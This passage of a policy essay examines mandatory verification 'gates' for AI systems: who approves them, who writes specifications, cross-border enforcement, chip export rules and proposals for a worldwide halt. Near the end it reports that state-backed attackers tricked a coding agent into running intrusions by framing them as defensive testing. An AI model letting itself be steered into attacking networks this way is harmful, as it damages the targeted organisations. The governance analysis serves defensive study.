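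A licence can be nearly universal and still cost almost nothing if the check is simple. To get a basic website certificate, an applicant only has to show control of the site's address, which a fraudulent shop can do. Certifying a grid controller is harder because someone has to judge a world model, and no program can do that.

### Whether gates would concentrate power

Critics of mandatory gates expect them to favour large companies, and many supporters share part of this worry. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling AI chips would have "significant potential for abuse". Aguirre concedes that within a country his controls look "a lot like a nationalization of computation", but thinks this would be safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI itself. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that technical safety work will not be enough if the first company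 to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

Part of the concern is that fixed costs and lobbying favour large firms. Another part is dependence on whoever issues the approvals. Every browser trusted every listed certificate authority to vouch for any site, so a break-in at one small Dutch company exposed Google's users in Iran. *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security* quotes a report that found authorities in around 50 countries, any of which might force an authority to issue false certificates for spying.

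Aguirre and Petrie et al. both suggest sharing the decision among several authorities. The table shows how this could help if each authority independently had a 10% chance of deciding wrongly.

| Who must approve | Chance that a dangerous system gets approval | Chance that a safe system is refused |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
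| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule does well on both measures. The web's system for issuing certificates resembles the second row. The figures are optimistic, because authorities can share a blind spot or a political interest. Five signatures would be no safer than one if all five authorities used the same faulty world model.

Petrie and colleagues also propose a minimum set of permissions that no authority could take away, which they liken to a bill of rights. A chip whose licence had lapsed could still work in a small group of chips, or run models that the authorities had permanently cleared. This would limit how much harm an authority could do by refusing a licence. However, a mistake in the minimum rules would be very hard to correct, since nobody could force owners to install the new version.

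Supporters also argue that gates could spread power more widely than the alternatives. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann described a company that announces it has built extremely powerful AI and made it safe, and asks everyone to trust it. Outsiders can't tell whether either claim is true, or whether the company took their interests into account. With a gate, they could inspect the world model, the specification and the verifier. Her co-author Ben Goldhaber thought this would suit groups that distrust one another, because each could see how the others arrived at their guarantees.

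They also expect a public standard to leave firms plenty of freedom. In Ammann's example, a car that has passed its safety checks may drive on Italian motorways, and manufacturers can still invent new shapes and colours. Firms would have to disclose only what is relevant to safety and to working with other systems. The comparison is fair if the specification limits outcomes, such as the probability of a blackout, but not if the rule prescribes a method or requires one company's world model.

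Openness also has a practical limit. A detailed world model of a national grid would show an attacker where the grid is weakest, so the government would probably restrict access to the model. The public would then have to rely on the few people allowed to read it, which is closer to the trust that Ammann wanted to avoid.

### What ARIA would make open

Whether an open toolkit lowers the cost of entry depends on which parts are open. ARIA's first plan required the modelling language and the proof checker to be open source, and allowed patents on them only with a promise not to use those patents aggressively. Dalrymple's reason was that a patchwork of private rights would make it harder for rivals to check one another's certificates. Ammann's 2026 plan still makes the whole toolkit open source or permissively licensed by default.

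Dalrymple thought the AI that would write models and proofs could also help people misuse AI, so ARIA planned for a single institution to develop it in secret, under a board with a duty to humanity as a whole. ARIA has since dropped that work, and commercial models can now write proofs, so a start-up can rent one instead of applying to a closed institute.

The first plan treated world models for particular industries as the property of whichever team built them, and the 2026 plan still allows applications to contain proprietary parts. These models are likely to be among the most expensive parts of a gate. If a regulator approved only one model of the national grid, and an established supplier owned it, a newcomer could download the checker for free but still couldn't enter the market without its rival's permission.

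Open software doesn't guarantee competition, even when it covers the whole product. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, notes that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. A regulator that didn't want to pay for a public world model could instead require the owner of an approved one to license it on fair terms.

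### Who writes the specification

Even if every part were open, someone would have to choose the rules. In a discussion of *Provably Safe AI* on LessWrong, Omohundro wrote that the proposed hardware would make powerful systems obey "rules that humanity selects". The checker has no part in that selection. One of Dalrymple's example specifications can be written as

P(someone in V is harmed who would have been unhurt had the AI done nothing) < 1/10,000.

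Before the checker can run, people have to decide who belongs to the group V, what counts as harm and whether the limit should be one in 10,000. Changing any of these decisions changes the specification, and the checker will work equally well with each version.

A hypothetical region has 90,000 homes in a city and 10,000 in a valley, and every home loses power for three hours a year. A gated AI controller could reduce the average to one hour. If the specification limits only the average, the controller can meet it by never disconnecting the city and disconnecting the valley for ten hours. A specification that limited every home to one hour would rule this out. Under the first specification, people in the valley could download the open checker and confirm that the proof was valid, but they would still lose power for ten hours a year.

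Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of specifications, with AI helping them notice omissions. They also propose higher-level rules, enforced by hardware, for changing the lower-level ones, for example through a voting procedure. Such rules protect a fair procedure once it exists, but somebody has to write them too. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early chips could restrict their own future rules, because engineers would first need a formal definition of a concept as vague as "backdoor". They add that those in power might not choose to restrict themselves.

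ARIA's answer is the deliberation among affected groups that Dalrymple included in his first plan and called a "sociotechnical gate". He saw a substantial danger that, without it, specifications would leave out the interests of some of the people they affect. He also wanted formulas for finding a fair compromise. ARIA has since funded six teams, from fields including economics, law and philosophy, to study how specifications can reflect society's values.

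The best-known compromise formula is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option with the highest product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. In the example, let c and v be the hours that each home in the city and the valley loses. Since the average is one hour, 0.9c + 0.1v = 1. If the city and the valley bargain as two equal parties, the formula maximises

(3 − c)(3 − v).

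If every household is a party, the product has 100,000 factors, one for each home. The results are very different:

| Parties to the bargain | Hours lost per city home | Hours lost per valley home |
|---|---|---|
| The city alone | 0 | 10 |
| The city and the valley, as equals | 1.1 | 0 |
| Every household | 1 | 1 |

The formula is the same in each case, so the outcome depends on who is included. Ammann also warned on The Cognitive Revolution against treating democracy as a way of adding up fixed preferences, because people change their minds when they hear why their neighbours disagree. A city resident who had met someone in the valley with a home dialysis machine might accept a few extra minutes without power. Such discussion takes time and needs an organiser, and whoever chose the participants would have considerable influence over the specification.

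## What happens when only some countries require gates

Even a fair specification applies only where a government can enforce it, and people can use most AI models from anywhere. A regulator can require a gate wherever an AI must act through equipment inside the country, such as a power grid or a hospital's machines. It has much less power over an agent that runs on a foreign company's servers or on a model anyone can download.

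### A foreign controller on a national grid

Suppose a country requires a gate for any AI that switches power lines, and its grid operator rents a controller that runs on a foreign company's servers. A gate in the operator's control room, much like Malik's, checks each command before it reaches a switch.

The regulator has to inspect the gate and its world model, both of which are in the country. The regulator doesn't need access to the foreign company's neural network or the company's cooperation. The gate works the same way if the operator replaces the controller with a downloaded Chinese model. Enforcement is fairly easy because a country has few grid operators and they can't move their power lines abroad.

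A hospital can similarly put a gate between an AI and the pump that delivers a drug. A doctor could still use a personal phone to ask a foreign chatbot about the dose, but the gate would check any dose before the pump delivered it.

Ungated AI in one country can still harm a neighbour that requires gates. For example, if the two countries connect their grids, a fault that starts in one can spread to the other. Engineers can include such faults in the world model, but the gated country's gate then needs wider safety margins and blocks more safe actions.

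### A purchasing agent from abroad

Suppose the same country requires gates for AI agents that buy supplies, and a small company would prefer an ungated agent. It could subscribe to a service in a country without the rule. The law may formally cover that service, as the EU's AI Act covers foreign companies whose AI affects people in the EU, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). A provider with European offices has good reason to obey, but one with no staff or property in Europe can ignore a fine, and its customers can hide where they are.

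The company could also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on its own computers. The regulator would then have no provider to fine. The model's developer could include a gate in the download, but the company could delete it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages safeguards before release because developers can hardly monitor such models afterward. Training a model to refuse some requests makes it safer but doesn't force every action through a check.

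In the earlier cost example, an operator that paid for 20% of the harm gained 1.1 per task by avoiding the gate. If the regulator detects one ungated task in 10,000, the fine has to exceed 11,000, or eleven times the harm from an accident, to outweigh that gain. By contrast, the regulator could check whether the grid had a gate with one visit to its control room.

The regulator can do better by checking the payment instead of the agent. If banks had to refuse any company payment without a recorded approval, the rule would apply whichever AI placed the order. This works only when an action passes through a business that the country already regulates, so it would not stop an agent from writing malware or breaking into a foreign network.

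### How one country's rule can spread

A strict rule sometimes spreads without a treaty, because firms would rather make one product for the whole world. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, described how the EU exports its standards without needing other countries' cooperation. In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions:

- The market is so large that few global firms can afford to leave it.
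- Its regulators are able to write and enforce detailed rules.
- Its politicians want those rules to be strict.
- The rules cover something that can't easily move. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can leave.
- Firms find it impractical or unprofitable to make a different version for each market.

The EU has a large market, and hospitals and power grids can't leave it. But it may lack the capacity to regulate gates, because few people can judge a formal specification. Its political will has also weakened, and it has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (January 2026) had warned that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would undermine the EU's credibility as a global rule-setter.

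Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's theory to the draft AI Act. They tentatively expected firms to sell some compliant high-risk systems outside the EU as well, especially medical devices. They thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

Governments may also copy a law. Siegmann and Anderljung considered this particularly likely in countries that trade heavily with the EU, because incompatible rules hinder trade. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that countries adopt European rules to keep market access, with no democratic say for the people affected and little regard for local conditions. With gates, ignoring local conditions would also be a technical error, because a country that copied the EU's specification for a grid controller word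 for word would still need a world model of its own grid.

### Gated and ungated versions side by side

Whether a gate would spread depends most on Bradford's fifth condition, that firms keep a single version of their product across countries. They may do so for legal, technical or economic reasons. A merger between global companies, for example, can't go ahead in one country and fail in another. Software is often easier to vary by country. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that Tesla used a software update to reduce the functions of its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Europe, to comply with local rules, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

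Late forking means making two versions of a product that differ only near the end of production. Early forking, such as training a second model on different data, costs much more. A runtime gate allows late forking, since the firm can use the same AI everywhere and switch the gate off where it isn't required. A static proof may require early forking if the firm has to retrain or compress the network before a verifier can handle it.

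Let D be the fixed cost of keeping a separate ungated version, g the profit a firm loses on each foreign task if it uses the gate, and N the number of foreign tasks. The firm should sell the gated version everywhere only if

D > g·N.

Suppose gating costs 2p per task (g) and a firm handles 100 million foreign tasks (N), so gating its foreign customers would cost £2 million. If the ungated version needs only a switch that costs £50,000 to maintain, the firm will sell both versions. If it needs a separate model costing £20 million, the firm will sell the gated version everywhere. Above a billion foreign tasks, the separate model would cost less than gating, so firms with the most foreign business have the most reason to keep two versions.

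*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that companies providing AI agents overwhelmingly serve more than one jurisdiction, so many would have to choose whether to run a runtime gate in countries that don't require one. Most would probably switch it off where the law allowed. They might still use the same logs and risk assessments everywhere, since Siegmann and Anderljung expected requirements for record-keeping and risk management to be among the most likely to spread.

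Customers could change this calculation. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality, and campaigners have criticised Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. A hospital in a country without a mandate might similarly insist on the gated version, which would make g negative and give the firm no reason to remove the gate.

### Products that firms have withheld from Europe

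Firms already treat Europe separately when its rules are inconvenient. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

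GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. That is weak evidence of how firms will respond to the Act, because the Commission couldn't enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe, possibly because regulators had clarified how data protection law applied.

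In June, Apple held back its Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU and gave no release date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals.

These cases show that large firms will delay releasing products in Europe, but they are a biased sample of how firms respond to regulation. When a company changes a product worldwide to satisfy the EU, nobody records a delay, so the figures can't show whether firms withhold products more often than they comply everywhere. They do suggest that a country that required gates would go without some products, at least at first.

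### Moving the work abroad

Users can also avoid a rule by moving their operations. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a hedge fund might move its assets out of the EU if regulation made a financial product too expensive, but ordinary consumers would stay. The draft AI Act covered imported AI, so firms couldn't avoid it by buying AI from abroad. But it didn't cover manufactured goods that contain no AI, even if an AI managed the factory that made them.

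A gate mandate would have the same gap. If a country required gates for AI agents that write software, companies could use ungated agents abroad and import the finished program. Moving a factory is expensive, but a software company may only have to rent a different server. Office work is therefore much more likely to move than grid control or surgery.

A country that requires gates could reduce the risk from ungated foreign AI by checking the products it imports. For example, it might require a proof that medical software never exceeds a maximum dose, whoever or whatever wrote it. That would protect patients from overdoses, but it wouldn't stop a foreign agent from doing harm while writing the program.

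### Accepting foreign certificates

Mutual recognition, in which countries accept one another's certificates, would lower the cost of complying with several mandates. Proofs suit mutual recognition unusually well because a country can run the proof checker itself instead of trusting a foreign laboratory. But the country must still accept the specification and the world model, so a certificate for the French grid would be of little use in Japan.

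Countries also have to trust one another's judgement. Suppose approval by any one of 27 countries opens the whole market. With the 10% error rate assumed earlier for each authority, the chance that at least one approves a dangerous system is 94%. Developers would have good reason to apply first wherever approval was easiest. Governments might then recognise fewer foreign certificates, as the members of the Common Criteria agreement did. As a compromise, countries could recognise the proof but each approve the world model themselves.

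### How soon ungated models catch up

A gate mandate in the United States and Europe would matter less if open-weight models from elsewhere were nearly as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match the leading proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

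Suppose certifying a new leading model takes six months and open-weight models stay 93 days behind. An ungated equivalent would then be free to download almost three months before the certified model went on sale. A runtime gate that worked with any model would avoid the certification delay.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry estimates the gap at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In an earlier test, in July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to break into. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest proprietary models, with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times in ten (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

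Chinese developers may fall further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

### Restricting chips and models

The United States has tried to limit foreign AI by restricting access to the chips it runs on. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The export-control bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around chip export limits (BIS, 2026).

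Suppliers now need a licence if they know their advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides such companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work between sites. The requirement also applies if a data centre changes its use later, and existing services have 90 days to get a licence. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies there.

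A government could use the rule's method to deny computing power to ungated AI, although the rule itself does not concern gates. This would work best against developers training new models, who need thousands of chips from a few suppliers. Someone running a downloaded agent may need only a handful, far below the rule's threshold. It is also much harder for a data centre to check whether a customer's agents pass through a gate than to find out where the customer has its headquarters, unless the chips themselves can do the checking. Only countries with power over the supply of chips can use this method.

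The US government has also restricted models directly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

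Siegmann and Anderljung had expected firms to separate customers cheaply, for example by checking internet addresses, and had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely. The June order had worldwide consequences because it depended on who the users were as well as where. A gate mandate written that way could also force a firm to gate its product everywhere or withdraw it. But the November rule abolished an earlier administration's export classification for model weights, and licensing cannot recover copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

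### Proposals for worldwide enforcement

Some researchers want an international system that could stop dangerous AI everywhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI.

| Scenario | What happens | What governments would have to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI, then use them | AI chips around the world and what they are doing |
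| US National Project | The US government races for control of advanced AI | Its lead over rivals, theft of its models, and signs that its own AI is unsafe |
| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little government control | Private developers, and when their models become dangerous |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals slow down for fear of attacks on their AI projects | One another's projects, closely enough to know when to act |

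The institute favours the first scenario and considers the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in the others. The sabotage scenario needs security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also from the institute, describes how a halt might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

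Inspectors would have to find the world's AI chips and check how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have about one-fiftieth of the computing power that triggers the US rule of November 2026. The coalition would restrict chip exports to countries that did not join, and could respond to violations with sanctions and then stronger measures.

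The agreement would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would, in about 4.2 years, take only 10²², and nobody would have to approve it. Governments would therefore monitor researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, according to the plan.

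Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, that secret projects or new methods needing less computing could defeat it, and that governments could abuse its surveillance powers. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later. Aguirre's plan, described earlier, likewise starts with national oversight and liability and leaves binding international agreements until later. A narrower deal may come sooner. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reported in November that Brussels was considering a global AI agreement after the US midterm elections.

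A worldwide gate mandate would be harder to monitor than a ban on large training runs, because agents can run on small computers almost anywhere, while large training runs need many chips at a limited number of sites. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can cause a catastrophe through ordinary use, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more invasive measures. A treaty covering only gates for power grids would be much easier to verify, because inspectors could visit the control rooms.

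### Ungated attackers and gated defenders

Criminals and hostile governments won't install a gate that stops their attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that a few break-ins succeeded. The attackers had tricked the agent into treating the work as defensive security testing.

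A gate at the provider might have stopped the attacks, because it could have required proof of permission from each network's owner, whatever the agent believed. Attackers could then switch to an open-weight model. Barry estimates that this would set them back six or seven months in capability, which would help defenders only temporarily. Attackers could also afford many attempts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65, though no public model completed that test.

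Gated defenders don't necessarily lose to faster attackers. An agent can search its own company's code for flaws without changing anything, so a gate need not slow that work. The gate matters more when the agent tries to disconnect a machine or install a fix, but checking simple rules is fast, and engineers can approve some emergency actions in advance. A specification that forbids a necessary action is more dangerous than the delay. For example, a rule against ever interrupting a hospital database could leave an intruder connected to it.

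Slow certification could also leave defenders with old models while attackers used new ones. A runtime gate around whichever model is available would help, and it would protect defenders from another decision like the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one safeguard against losing access to foreign AI. Banning ungated open-weight models outright could remove that safeguard, but a country could keep it by requiring a local gate. Moonshot warns that its Kimi K3 model may make unexpected decisions and advises users to set explicit limits where it has to stay within bounds.

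Much of a defender's safety also comes from ordinary precautions. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Fixing these weaknesses works against both gated and ungated attackers, and so does the verified software that ARIA now funds.

### Armed forces

Armed forces have stronger reasons than most to refuse a gate that outsiders control. They may fear that it could block an operation, a concern raised by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Showing inspectors the specification could also help an enemy learn what a weapon will never do. The EU's AI Act already exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments also face a version of ARIA's two-player game, in which restraint puts a government at a disadvantage if the other side stays ungated.

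An army may still want gates of its own. A drone that can't fire outside a set area is less likely to kill the army's own soldiers, and checking its position takes very little time. The commander can change the area when the mission changes and can keep it secret. But a rival government can't see the gate, so it has little reason to gate its own weapons in return.
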